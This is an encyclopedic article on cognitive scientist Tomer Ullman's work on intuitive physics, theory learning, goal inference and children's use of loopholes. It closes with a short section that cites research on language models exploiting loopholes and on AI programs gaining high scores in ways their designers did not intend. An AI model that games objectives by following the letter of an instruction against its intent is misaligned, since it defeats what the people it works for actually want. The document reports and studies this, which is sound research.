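# Tomer Ullman: career and research in computational cognitive science

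## Education, appointments, collaborators and public presence

Tomer D. Ullman is a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, where he is the Morris Kahn Associate Professor of Psychology and heads the Computation, Cognition, and Development lab. He studies common sense, such as how people with no special training know roughly where a falling glass will land or guess why somebody left a party early. He builds computational models of that knowledge and compares their predictions with the judgments of adults and children. In recent years he has also given psychologists' tests to language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text and are then usually trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Shimon Ullman, who studies vision and publishes in related journals, is a different researcher.

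### Career

Ullman received a B.Sc. in physics and cognitive science from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2008 and a Ph.D. from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015, according to his lab's biographical page, *Tomer Ullman*. Joshua Tenenbaum advised his doctoral thesis in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The thesis, *On the nature and origin of intuitive theories* (Ullman, 2015), develops formal models of everyday reasoning about objects and people.

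Ullman was introduced to cognitive development, the study of how thinking changes from infancy onward, through seminars and talks in his first years at MIT. He told Annie Brookman-Byrne in an interview for the website BOLD that when he started the doctorate he "didn't even realize it was a topic to be studied".

From 2015 to 2018, Ullman was a postdoctoral associate at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, an MIT research centre partnered with Harvard. He then joined Harvard's Department of Psychology, where his co-author Elizabeth Spelke studies what infants understand.

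He was an assistant professor at Harvard by November 2019, when The Harvard Gazette's *Physics, real and fictional* (2019) described him as one, so he started there in 2018 or 2019. He still held that rank in 2023, when he was a guest on the podcast Data Skeptic. By June 2026 Harvard University's *Faculty* listed him as Morris Kahn Associate Professor, so he was promoted between 2023 and 2026. Harvard's brain science site still lists him as an assistant professor. On his homepage, Ullman also lists an affiliation with the Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence.

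### Tenenbaum's group and the idea of an intuitive theory

Tenenbaum's laboratory at MIT is the Computational Cognitive Science Group. The World Economic Forum's *Josh Tenenbaum* summarises his expertise as "reverse engineering human intelligence in computational terms" and engineering more human-like machine learning. Reverse engineering a device means starting from what it does and working back to a design that would do the same. For the mind, that means writing a program that takes in what a person sees, running it on the same problems, and checking whether it gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes. In principle, the two goals support each other, because a program that reproduces human judgment is both a hypothesis about the mind and a candidate design for a machine.

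Much of the group's work, and nearly all of Ullman's, rests on the idea of an intuitive theory. This is an everyday, mostly unspoken model of how some part of the world works, which people use to explain and predict events. Ullman usually illustrates this with a thrown coffee mug. An onlooker can picture where the mug will land, whether it will smash and how far the pieces will scatter by using intuitive physics, an understanding of how objects move, fall, collide and support each other. The onlooker will also wonder why anyone would throw a mug, and will draw on intuitive psychology to answer, understanding other people's actions in terms of goals, beliefs and costs.

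Ullman holds that common sense is structured like a scientific theory, which explains what can be observed through things that cannot, such as forces, and so applies to new cases. In common sense, weight and solidity explain how objects behave, and beliefs and desires explain how people behave. The rival view is that people sort scenes by their surface features, as a program might learn to label pictures of flying mugs "anger". Such a classifier may do well on familiar scenes, but it cannot answer what would have happened if the mug had been made of foam or the thrower had been a juggler. In his thesis, Ullman argued against a pure classifier account of intuitive psychology as a step toward a model with explicit social goals.

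In *Building Models of Commonsense Reasoning*, Ullman describes his goal as "both a functional and algorithmic account" of how people build this knowledge. A functional account states the problem the mind solves and what a good solution would be. An algorithmic account gives the steps by which a mind with limited time and memory reaches an exact or approximate answer. The distinction matters because a model can match people's average judgments while computing them in a way no brain could.

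At the functional level the standard tool is Bayesian inference: revising the probability of a hypothesis by combining its prior plausibility with how well it predicts the evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*, the rule is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses under consideration.

The mug example can be worked through with invented numbers and only two hypotheses. Either the mug slipped from its owner's hand as she gestured, or she threw it in anger. Mugs slip much more often than people throw them, so the slip starts with a probability of 0.9 and the throw with 0.1. The mug landed on the far side of the room. A slipping mug would travel that far perhaps 5% of the time, and a thrown one 60% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the slip and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the throw. These add up to 0.105,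 and 0.06 / 0.105 is about 0.57, so the distance alone raises the probability of a throw from 10% to about 57%.

Then the owner gasps and apologises. Suppose people do this 80% of the time after a slip and 20% after a throw, however far the mug went. The products become 0.036 for a slip and 0.012 for a throw, so the probability of a throw drops to 25%.

The arithmetic is easy, but explaining where the 5% and the 80% come from is harder. The onlooker's intuitive physics supplies the first figure, since it covers how far a loose mug travels, and the onlooker's intuitive psychology supplies the second. A hierarchical Bayesian model, the framework of Ullman's thesis, adds a level on top, where general theories set the probabilities of specific hypotheses, which in turn predict the data. The same rule can then revise the theory as well as the verdict on one mug, which gives a way to describe a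 child learning how the world works.

Psychologists who distrust this approach point out that a modeller who can choose priors freely can fit almost any judgment after the fact. This objection is much weaker when researchers fix a model's parameters in advance and then test it on new cases than when the model has many adjustable parameters and little data. Ullman's experiments are best read with that difference in mind.

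### Collaborators

From his doctoral years into the 2020s, Ullman has published steadily with Tenenbaum, including chapters in the 2024 book *Bayesian Models of Cognition*. Noah Goodman, who was in Tenenbaum's group before moving to Stanford, worked with them on how a learner might search for a new theory. He also worked with Ullman and Yang Xu on a model of spatial language, the words people use to say where things are.

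Samuel Gershman and Brenden Lake overlapped with Ullman at MIT. Gershman was a postdoctoral fellow there from 2013 to 2015, according to The Transmitter's *Samuel Gershman*, and Lake (2025) gives the dates of his doctorate as 2009 to 2014. Lake, now at Princeton, brought the group's ideas to machine learning. In 2017 he, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman published a long article on what AI research could take from the study of human learning. Gershman now has a laboratory in the same Harvard department as Ullman, and the two still write together.

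Spelke connected the models to infants and young children. The lab's list of joint papers, *Josh Tenenbaum*, includes one by Ullman, Spelke, Tenenbaum and others on how children reason about objects hidden under a cloth. Another, with Kevin Smith as first author, models the surprise people feel when an object breaks the rules of physics.

At Harvard, Ullman gained more collaborators, mostly postdoctoral researchers and students. An older roster, *Lab Members*, lists Ilona Bass, Sophie Bridgers and Mariel Goddu as postdocs, Felix Sosa and Yichen Li as graduate students, and Eric Bigelow without a title. The publication list on Ullman's homepage shows roughly who works on what.

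Ullman studies teaching with Bass and Elizabeth Bonawitz, a Harvard researcher on children's learning, and especially how learners react to a teacher who seems to be teaching without thinking. He works with Bridgers, Peng Qian and Laura Schulz, an MIT professor who studies how children learn, on loopholes, in which people follow the wording of a request while knowingly defeating its intent. Although Schulz is at MIT, her recent papers with Ullman date from his years at Harvard. He and Halely Balaban study the limits of imagination, such as how many moving objects a person can follow in their imagination. With Sosa and Gershman, he has studied when people predict a physical event by running it through step by step in the mind and when they take a shortcut.

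Ullman's main collaborators on the language-model papers are Jennifer Hu, Bigelow and Sonia Murthy. Hu also works with him on how people distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable. Murthy studies the range of concepts that language models express and how the models trade one value against another, while Bigelow studies how a model's text can branch at particular words.

The same list shows the lab's work shifting towards AI. Four of the 18 items for 2024 test or evaluate AI systems, compared with six of 18 for 2025, all of which deal with language models. The other two thirds of the 2025 items are still about people, so Ullman should not be classified as mainly an AI researcher, even though his AI work may reach the widest audience. An advertisement for a postdoc in his lab also suggests a continued focus on people. Harvard University's *Postdoctoral Fellow in Psychology* (2026), which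 a jobs site carried in May 2026, describes a position studying theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others and reason about them), pragmatics (how listeners infer a speaker's intended meaning from their words) and "scripted" behaviour.

### Teaching, fellowship and writing on life-changing decisions

Ullman lists two courses. "Decisions, Big and Small: The Cognitive Science of Making Up Your Mind" is a general class for undergraduates in their second year or later. "Imagination, Pretense, and Make-Believe Worlds" is an advanced seminar for senior undergraduates and new graduate students who want to do research on imagery and imagination.

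The first course is related to his writing on choices that change the person who makes them. His lab's page lists three pieces on the subject from 2019 and 2020, including *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* and *Models of Transformative Decision-Making*. The textbook method for making a decision is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the highest total. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued that this method fails for a choice such as whether to have a first child, because nobody can know beforehand what the experience will be like, and it may replace the preferences the person would have used to judge it.

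These are separate difficulties, and the first looks easier to solve. A Bayesian can treat an unknown value like any other unknown quantity and average over the possibilities. But averaging does not settle whether the preferences of the person choosing should count, or those of the person they will become as a result.

From 2022 to 2024 Ullman held a research fellowship from the Jacobs Foundation, which funds work on learning and child development. The foundation's *Tomer Ullman* describes plans for three projects. Two of them, on how children detect automatic behaviour and on when they begin to use loopholes, became major lines of research in his lab. The third is a formal model of play. Ullman proposed that play is a distinct mental operation in which a child supposes some goals, beliefs and constraints and then plans within the supposed situation. If that is right, children should prefer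 a challenge when a problem is part of a game, but choose the easy solution when it is serious. He suggested that this habit is useful to a species whose surroundings keep changing. The National Science Foundation and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines have also funded his research.

### Public presence

Ullman is on X as @TomerUllman and on Bluesky as tomerullman.bsky.social. He also explains his research in interviews, usually with a small puzzle.

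In 2019 Ullman asked readers of The Harvard Gazette whether a wizard would find it harder to levitate a frog or turn it to stone. Most people find the answer obvious, which illustrates his finding with John McCoy of the Wharton School that people's sense of real physics also shapes the magic they invent, so some impossible acts seem more impossible than others. In the Data Skeptic episode *AI Fails on Theory of Mind Tasks*, he discussed variations on two classic tests from child psychology and explained how language models could fail them.

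Ullman's fullest public statement on AI and childhood is the conversation with Brookman-Byrne. He recalled that Alan Turing, in the 1950 article that introduced the Turing test, had suggested building a machine that learns like a child. Developmental psychologists ask what children are born with and how they learn the rest, and engineers likewise have to decide what to build into a machine and what to let it learn. Ullman said the two fields had drifted apart but were drawing close again.

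Ullman wants to study human-like machines and also "machine-like humans", people who seem to follow a script without thinking. He argued that if pupils stop listening to a teacher who behaves like a robot, that is a problem for "the current rush to make learning more automated". He presented this as a danger to investigate and did not claim that automated teaching fails. He added that plenty of automatic behaviour is harmless and that people expect it of one another in many situations.

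## How people learn theories and predict what objects will do

In his thesis, Ullman asks how people come to know such things as how mugs fall and how angry people behave. A child might have a bag of metal bars that all look the same, where some pairs pull together and others do nothing. The child can't see which bars are magnets, because a magnet is defined by the laws of magnetism, and those laws are about magnets. The child therefore seems to need the laws to learn the concept of a magnet, and vice versa. Ullman calls this the "chicken and egg" problem.

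The thesis proposes that learners solve this circular problem by trial and error. They guess a law and a concept together, and keep both if the pair explains what they have seen.

### Learning a theory by random search

Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, turned this proposal into a program. Stochastic search means searching by partly random steps. In the program, a theory is a set of logical laws, and a good theory of the metal bars needs three:

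- interacts(X, Y) if magnet(X) and magnet(Y)
- interacts(X, Y) if magnet(X) and metal(Y)
- interacts(X, Y) if interacts(Y, X)

"Metals" here are bars that stick to magnets but not to each other. Some bars are neither magnets nor metals and stick to nothing. Ten bars make 45 pairs, and a child could memorise the result for each pair. The three laws, plus a label for each bar, hold the same information in less space. The laws also apply to new bars. For example, a new bar that sticks to a known metal must be a magnet.

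The theories come from a probabilistic grammar. Just as a grammar of English builds a sentence by choosing phrases and filling them with words, the program's grammar builds laws through a series of choices, each with a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives P(T), the probability of theory T before any data come in. Each is below 1, so longer theories, which usually take more choices, tend to start out less probable. The grammar also has templates, ready-made patterns that recur in many subjects, such as "if X does something to Y, then Y does it to X". Ullman and colleagues found that the search could finish in a reasonable time only with these templates.

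The program scores each theory by Bayes' rule, without the denominator, which is the same for every theory:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(D | T) is the theory's fit to the data D. A set of laws predicts nothing until the learner decides which bars count as magnets, so the program runs an inner search for each theory. It starts with random labels, reconsiders them one bar at a time, and estimates the fit from the best set of labels it finds. This is also its way out of the chicken-and-egg problem. A new law can contain a concept that is only a blank symbol, and the inner search gives that symbol a meaning by working out which bars it should cover.

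The grammar generates infinitely many theories, so no learner could score them all. The program holds one theory at a time and keeps trying to change it. It might add a law, delete one, or swap one concept for another. It then compares the new theory, T′, with the current one:

r = [P(D | T′) × P(T′)] / [P(D | T) × P(T)] × [Q(T | T′) / Q(T′ | T)]

Q(T′ | T) is the probability of proposing T′ when the current theory is T. The last fraction corrects for changes that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. The program moves to T′ with probability min(1, r). (The article prints "maximum", an evident slip, since a probability cannot exceed 1.)

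As an invented example, suppose T′ adds a law to T. T′ fits the data twice as well, but because it is longer, it was only a quarter as probable beforehand. If the proposals are symmetric, the last fraction is 1. Then r = 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the program accepts T′ half the time.

The program sometimes accepts a worse theory because, if it took only improvements, it could get stuck on a mediocre theory that no single change makes better. Over time it becomes less likely to accept worse theories, because it raises r to a slowly increasing power, a technique called annealing. At a power of 3, the chance of accepting the theory in the example would fall from 1/2 to 1/8. Ullman and colleagues see a parallel in child development, since young children adopt and drop ideas quickly and older children hold on to them longer.

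They tested the program on three magnets, five metals and two inert bars. They gave it every true interaction but no laws or concepts. In 50 of 70 runs, each 1,600 steps long, the program found the correct theory or a logical equivalent. In the other 20, it found part of the theory. Most often, it first put magnets and metals into a single class whose members all interact with each other. That theory predicts 28 interacting pairs, of which 18 are real. The other ten are pairs of metals, which do not interact. Later the program split the class in two, much as a child can split one concept into two.

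In a second test, on categories and their properties ("a canary is a bird", "a bird can fly"), 52 of 60 runs found the two missing laws. This problem was easier because Ullman and colleagues had supplied the other two.

They also varied the number of metals. The one-class theory makes one false prediction with two metals and ten with five. With few metals, the one-class theory was the most common result, because treating an exception as noise was penalized less than adding laws. With more metals, the full theory became more common. A child who has not grasped an idea may therefore lack evidence, or have all the evidence but need more time to think.

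The simulations show that random search can find a theory, with long plateaus and sudden jumps that resemble children's learning. They do not establish whether children search this way. Ullman and colleagues cite experiments in which young children worked out how many kinds of block there were while also working out the rules the blocks followed, but these experiments do not show what method the children used.

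Another objection comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept, because a learner has to be able to express a hypothesis before testing it. Ullman and colleagues grant this for an ideal learner, whose grammar contains every possible theory from the start. They reply that a real learner considers very few of those theories, so reaching one for the first time is a genuine discovery. That is a fair answer about the theories a child has actually thought of, but Fodor's objection still holds for what a child could ever think, and the origin of the grammar still needs explaining.

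### The debate with Laura Schulz

Random changes to a theory seem a poor model of how a child gets an idea, an objection Schulz has pressed for years. Ullman thanks her in his thesis as an adversary in "the ongoing Ullman vs. Schulz affair". In Ullman and Schulz's *Unit 3 Debate* (2015), which MIT OpenCourseWare published from a summer course, she illustrated the objection with a story about her daughter, then about three and a half. When the girl heard the announcement on a plane about turning off phones, she said at once that she knew it was because the plane is too noisy for anyone to hear.

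The girl gave a sensible kind of answer, though it was wrong. She did not say that planes and phones are both metal, or that both come from Ohio, although those ideas also fitted what she knew. A random search through her beliefs would turn up a great many ideas like these.

Schulz objected that the program spends much of its time in hopeless parts of the space of theories, which is infinite even with a grammar, templates and a preference for simplicity. She also objected that it ignores what people know about a problem before they solve it, for example that a "where" question calls for something like a map and a "who" question calls for a person. In MIT OpenCourseWare's transcript, she calls her alternative "goal-constrained hypothesis generation". The learner first works out what would count as an answer, then searches only among hypotheses of that kind.

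Ullman and Schulz's slides *Theories, imagination, and the generation of new ideas* (2015) describe experiments with children aged four to six, 16 in each experiment. The children saw a machine on which a ball either glided up and down or jumped between top and bottom. Some of the machine's parts moved smoothly and others clicked in and out. The children did not see which part produced which effect, but they tended to choose a smooth part for the smooth motion and a clicking part for the jumps.

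The children might simply have been matching like with like, so in another experiment they saw a smooth visual effect and had to say which part would make a smooth sound, or the reverse. The problem now involved switching senses, and their choices shifted. This suggests that the form of a problem guides children's answers. But as Schulz acknowledged, they were choosing among parts in front of them, and inventing an answer is harder.

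Ullman's reply began with "you're right". He agreed that searching one infinite space at random for every new problem would not work, and offered four repairs, three of them from colleagues:

- **Speed.** Steve Piantadosi had run many searches in parallel on graphics chips, about 30 times faster than on an ordinary processor. People may also reject huge numbers of bad ideas without noticing, so the girl's quick answer does not prove that her search was short.
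- **Relevance.** Owen Lewis's program changed the parts of a theory that a surprising new example had called into question.
- **Reuse.** Eyal Dechter's program saved useful pieces of old solutions, so that a long theory became a short combination of familiar parts.
- **Small spaces.** Ullman himself suggested building a new space for each problem out of remembered examples. He had a simple program recombine words from the titles of real romantic dramas, and the audience could not always tell its titles from ones that people had made up. He admitted that he had left out duds such as "Legend of Legend". His aim was perhaps one usable idea in five, where blind search might give one in a million.

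Schulz liked the repairs but thought they missed her point. Lewis's method still responded to data and did not use the question to guide it, and many problems need no new building blocks. She said massive speed might be the true explanation, though a less satisfying one. Ullman's method suited film titles because people remember many of them. But someone wondering how peppermints get their stripes may think of a swinging pendulum, which a list of sweets would not suggest.

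Schulz had the stronger argument on the main point. Ullman acknowledged on his closing slide that there was still a long way to go to meet her critique, and the 2012 article had already conceded that children explore more intelligently than its program does. But Schulz had no working program of her own, and she accepted random search once the search space was small enough. How children narrow that space for a kind of problem that is new to them remains unexplained.

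### A game engine in the mind

The magnetism program can predict that two bars will stick together, but not how fast or where they will meet. Ullman and colleagues acknowledged that its logical laws were too limited to capture even a two-year-old's intuitive physics, and suggested a language closer to mathematical equations.

Video games offered a model. A game's physics engine keeps a list of objects with their positions, speeds and weights. Many times a second, it moves each object a little, checks for collisions and updates the list. It has to keep up with the player, so programmers settle for results that look right. For instance, they may treat a character's body as a capsule, or leave a stationary crate out of the calculations until something hits it.

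In *Mind Games* (2017), Ullman, Spelke, Peter Battaglia and Tenenbaum proposed that many everyday physical judgments rest on a "mental physics engine" of this kind, a phrase from the abstract on the CoCoDev lab's *Publications* page. In this account, people run an approximate simulation and allow for their uncertainty about the starting conditions. If a tower of blocks falls in eight of ten slightly different imagined runs, they will be fairly confident that it is unstable. The comparison with games makes the claim more specific by suggesting which shortcuts the mind might take.

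A physics engine needs settings for how heavy and slippery objects are, which people do not always know. *Learning physical parameters from dynamic scenes* (Ullman, Stuhlmüller, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2018) examines whether people can learn these properties by watching objects move. The version of the experiment in Ullman's thesis used 60 five-second clips, six from each of ten artificial worlds. Pucks slid and collided on a flat surface, and hidden rules set their mass, the friction beneath them, the forces between them, and a force that could pull all of them in one direction. Between 25 and 30 people rated each clip.

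Ullman compared their answers with those of two methods for solving the problem. An ideal observer simulates the clip under every combination of rules and determines which best explains the observed paths. This is thorough but takes a lot of computation, because each extra rule multiplies the number of combinations. The other method takes less computation. It uses a few summary features of the clip and checks which rules usually produce them.

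People did fairly well, and were more likely to judge mass and friction correctly as the true values rose. But the 2018 article also reports systematic errors, which it interprets as signs of approximation. It proposes that people may use the easily computed features to make a first guess and then refine it by simulation. The errors are especially useful evidence because different methods can all give the right answer but tend to produce different errors.

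### The limits of mental simulation

At Harvard, Ullman began to study where simulation fails. "I subscribe to the theory", he said of the video-game idea in Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). But no brain could simulate a scene down to its atoms, so his lab looks for the "hacks and workarounds" that make simulation feasible.

The clearest result comes from his work with Halely Balaban, now at the Open University of Israel. Earlier research had shown that people can follow a handful of moving objects with their eyes. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) tested how many they can imagine moving at once. Participants watched an animated ball bounce and then vanish, imagined the rest of its motion, and indicated when it would reach a set point, such as the ground. Others did the same with two balls. Balaban and Ullman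 ran nine experiments with 313 people, an average of about 35 per experiment, and registered their plans in advance.

They compared a model in which people imagine two objects moving at once with a model in which people imagine one object's motion and then the other's. The models predict different errors. In a hypothetical example, two balls vanish together and would land after 1 second and 1.5 seconds. People who imagined both balls moving at once would signal the landings at those times, but people who finished the first ball before starting the second would take 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 seconds to reach the second landing.

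People's estimates were close to the truth with one ball, but with two, their responses fitted the one-at-a-time model better. Balaban and Ullman had expected a capacity of three or four.

Several follow-ups tested simpler explanations. The difficulty did not come from having to make two responses. It persisted when the balls passed behind something instead of vanishing, and when the physics was extremely simple. Offering more money for correct answers made little difference, so laziness is an unlikely cause. People did better when the two balls moved in tandem, but the limit remained. They did much better when both balls stayed in view, which suggests that the difficulty lies in imagining the motion.

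Ullman noted that this clashes with how imagination feels. He can close his eyes and "see a tower of blocks falling down", with no sense of a limit. In 2025, he and Balaban proposed a possible explanation: the mind, like game software, separates physics, which tracks objects as rough shapes, from graphics, which draws the detailed picture. If so, a person could vividly imagine a falling tower without working out the path of every block.

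People also avoid simulation when they can. In *Blending simulation and abstraction for physical reasoning*, Sosa, Gershman and Ullman asked people whether a falling ball would touch a target. People answered faster when they could trace a straight path to the target than when they couldn't, even when a full simulation would have taken the same time in both cases. They also made the mistakes expected from extending a straight line and ignoring the ball's actual motion. The paper's model combines simulation with this straight-line shortcut.

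Wang and Ullman (2025) extended the question of mental resources to liquids. Liquids are a hard case for any limit defined by a number of objects, because poured water has no obvious number of separate things to follow. A simulator that handles one body at a time would have to treat the water as a single mass or simplify it in some other way.

Critics doubt that people need a simulator for many of these judgments. The introduction to *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys, cites experiments in which people seemed to use a quick, inflexible link between what they saw and how they responded, which was good enough for the task without a step-by-step model. It treats the extent of mental simulation as an open question. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* makes a different criticism, that game-engine proposals have mostly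 left out ordinary mental processes such as attention.

Balaban and Ullman's study partly answers the second complaint, since it measures one such limit directly. It also gives some support to the idea that people simulate motion rather than rely on a learned link between kinds of motion and landing times. People's answers about two balls looked as if they had worked through one ball and then the other, and there is no obvious reason for that pattern if they had only learned the link. But this is one kind of task, and the straight-line errors in the falling-ball study fit the critics' account at least as well.

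On balance, these limits revise the game-engine account rather than overturn it. They suggest that the mental engine is slow and simulates very little at a time, instead of everything in a scene at once, and that people also rely on shortcuts. This revised account is more realistic but harder to refute, because its supporters can explain almost any failure as another shortcut unless they specify the shortcut in advance.

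The falling tower remains the hardest case because its blocks push on one another, so people cannot simulate them one at a time. They might treat the tower as a single object, simulate only the part most likely to slip, or judge its stability from its shape without simulating it.

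## How people infer goals, exploit loopholes and notice automatic behaviour

To predict what a person will do next, an observer has to know what that person wants, which nobody can see. In Ullman's account, people start by assuming that others act efficiently, and infer their goals from there. If a woman leaving a meeting passes the nearest door and walks to the far one, she probably wants something on that side of the building, because otherwise she would have used the nearest door.

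Cognitive scientists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning because it reverses planning, working back from an observed action to the goals that might have produced it. For each possible goal, the observer estimates how likely an efficient person with that goal would be to act this way, then applies Bayes' rule. Actions would reveal very little without the assumption of efficiency, because if people wandered at random, the walk to the far door would fit every goal equally well.

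### Helping and hindering

By 2009, researchers in Tenenbaum's group had used inverse planning to model how people guess which object somebody is heading for, or who is chasing whom. Helping is harder to model because it has no typical movement. A person can help by pushing, by clearing the way or by standing aside, and a push is a hindrance if the other person wanted to go somewhere else. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, dealt with this by making one agent's reward depend on another's, an idea Ullman carried into his thesis. If A is the agent who may be helping and B is the other one, then

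reward of A = ρ × expected reward of B − cost of A's action

A positive ρ (the Greek letter rho) makes A a helper, and a negative one makes A a hinderer. The size of ρ sets how much A cares about B compared with A's own effort. The formula doesn't include specific actions such as pushing or blocking, so A has to predict what B will do to work out which action would help or hinder B.

The model also allows for imperfect choices. The probability of an action rises with its value:

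P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The higher β is, the more reliably agents choose the best action. Ullman and his co-authors set it to 2. Suppose a boulder blocks B's path to a flower, and pushing it away is worth one unit more than standing still to a helper and one unit less to a hinderer. Each agent is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose its better action as its worse one, so a helper would push the boulder 88% of the time and a hinderer 12%. An observer who considered the two goals equally likely before seeing A push the boulder should now be 88% confident that A is helping. A second, equally informative move would raise this to about 98%.

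To test the model, they showed 20 adults 96 clips of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of them. The large agent could push the small one around, and in half the scenarios it could also move a boulder. After each clip, participants chose the large agent's goal from four options: the flower, the tree, helping or hindering. Many clips stopped early, while the action still fitted more than one goal.

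The rival model classified goals from ten movement cues, such as how far the large agent had just moved and how close it was to the small one. The researchers fitted this model to the participants' own answers, which should have given it an advantage. These were the correlations with people's judgments:

| Large agent's goal | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
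| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Movement cues were slightly better for predicting judgments about objects, which makes sense because an agent that wants a flower moves towards it. But the cue model often failed to distinguish helping from hindering, even when people were sure. When it was trained on scenarios without a boulder, its predictions for scenarios with one had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's judgments.

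This is good evidence against that classifier, but weaker evidence against classifiers in general. The ten cues included the small agent's distance from each object but not whether that distance was shrinking, which seems an obvious sign of help. Adding such cues might have narrowed the gap, although someone would still have to think of a new cue for each new way of helping.

The planning model also failed in some cases. In one scenario, the large agent nudged the small one a step towards the flower and then went to the tree. People saw the nudge as help, but the model did not, because the small agent had almost reached the flower and the nudge was wasted effort. Ullman and colleagues also noted that people often help others pursue goals they think are hopeless, which the model's formula cannot explain.

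### What ten-month-old infants expect

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) asked whether infants who cannot yet walk infer, as adults do, how much someone wants a goal from the effort they make to reach it. Their model assumes that an agent tries to maximise utility, the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there. An observer can therefore put limits on the reward by seeing what the agent will and will not do.

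The infants watched animated films. *How badly do you want something*, from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, describes one in which a red ball decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character. Each infant saw the agent with two targets. The agent jumped a low barrier to reach one target but turned back from a medium one, while for the other target it jumped the medium barrier and turned back only from a high one.

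If getting past the barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the agent must value one target at 1 to 2 units and the other at 2 to 3. The agent had reached both targets equally often, so an infant who only counted visits would see no difference between them.

In the test, both targets stood at the same distance on flat ground, and the agent went to one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The infants in the study looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the agent chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other.

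The infants might have responded to the height or length of the jump rather than to effort, so the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness in a second experiment and with gaps of different widths in a third. The result held each time. Across all 80 infants, the averages were 27.0 seconds for the less valued target and 21.6 for the more valued one.

Three experiments with different obstacles make a coincidence unlikely, and the team fixed its sample sizes and analyses in advance. Looking time can show that infants distinguish two events and, if longer looking means surprise, which one they expected, but it can't show what they were thinking. The difference of about five seconds is also an average over infants who varied widely.

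Liu and colleagues support the richer interpretation by comparing models. Of the models they tried, only the one with abstract costs and rewards accounted for their results and those of several earlier infant studies. Infants could still reach the same expectations in another way.

Liu and colleagues could not tell from the study whether infants judge cost by imagining exertion or by judging the physical force that a jump requires, a question that connects intuitive psychology to intuitive physics. They did not test costs that involve no force, such as risk or hard thinking. The study also does not show whether infants are born with this ability or develop it by watching other people and moving their own bodies.

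### How children use loopholes

A child who can work out what a parent wants can also find a way to avoid doing it. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) began a line of research on this behaviour with *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*. In *Loopholes*, a later paper from the same group, the senior author recalls telling a child, "It's time to put the tablet down". The child put it down on the table and kept watching the film.

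*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) draws on the group's work to list what a person needs to exploit a loophole. The child has to know his own goal, infer the parent's, see that the two conflict, and notice that the words allow another reading. A toddler who thought the parent was worried about the tablet's safety would also put it on the table, but he would not be using a loophole. The parent can't tell a loophole from a misunderstanding by the action alone, which makes it easier for the child to claim he misunderstood.

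According to Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children*, earlier work suggests that people turn to loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's and both giving in and disobeying would cost too much. The same arithmetic of rewards and costs shows why. Suppose the rest of the film is worth 5 points to the child, a flat refusal would bring 6 points' worth of trouble, and the loophole would bring 2:

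- Obeying gives 0.
- Refusing gives 5 − 6 = −1.
- Using the loophole gives 5 − 2 = 3.

The loophole is the child's best choice with these numbers, but different ones could change that. If the parent punished the loophole as harshly as a refusal, obeying would be best. If the penalty for refusing were only 1 point, the child would do better to refuse openly and score 4. The child may also care about what the parent wants, as a helper does in the maze model. If he lost another 4 points for defying the parent's wish, the loophole's score would drop to −1 and he would turn the film off.

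This reasoning requires the child to expect less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing. *Learning Loopholes* tested that expectation as part of four studies with 733 participants in the United States. The project began with a survey of 260 parents. According to BOLD, they reported that 60% of the children had used loopholes, typically from the age of five or six. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, reports in *Following the Letter or Spirit* that play and eating each accounted for nearly 30% of the examples. Many of these involved screens or sweets.

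In the study on getting into trouble, 108 children heard stories about a child who obeyed a parent, refused or used a loophole. On average, they expected the loophole to bring more trouble than obeying but less than refusing. Four-year-olds, however, expected as much trouble for a loophole as for a refusal, according to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*. Children aged five to eight expected less trouble for a loophole than for a refusal. Another 140 children, aged five to nine, had to invent loopholes on the spot, and older children were better at it.

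The parents' reports and the children's judgments both point to a change at around age five. Parents rely on memory and may mistake a four-year-old's loophole for honest confusion. The stories measure what children think will happen to somebody else, which may differ from what they would risk themselves. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. It does not show that children start using loopholes because they expect less trouble, since both changes could come from a better grasp of what other people mean.

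The children also predicted that others would use loopholes more when their goals conflicted with a parent's, as the cost argument implies. But using a loophole does not always reduce blame. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) found that people judge an intentional misunderstanding more harshly when it involves a moral violation. Ullman told BOLD that parents "shouldn't be worried" by everyday loophole use and that it seems a natural part of development.

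### Loopholes and language models

AI researchers have long described programs as finding loopholes when they earn a high score in a way their designers did not intend. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children*, Ullman and his co-authors object to this description as "an anthropomorphization", because a person who exploits a loophole understands the intended meaning and chooses another. A program that maximises a score may not represent the intended meaning at all.

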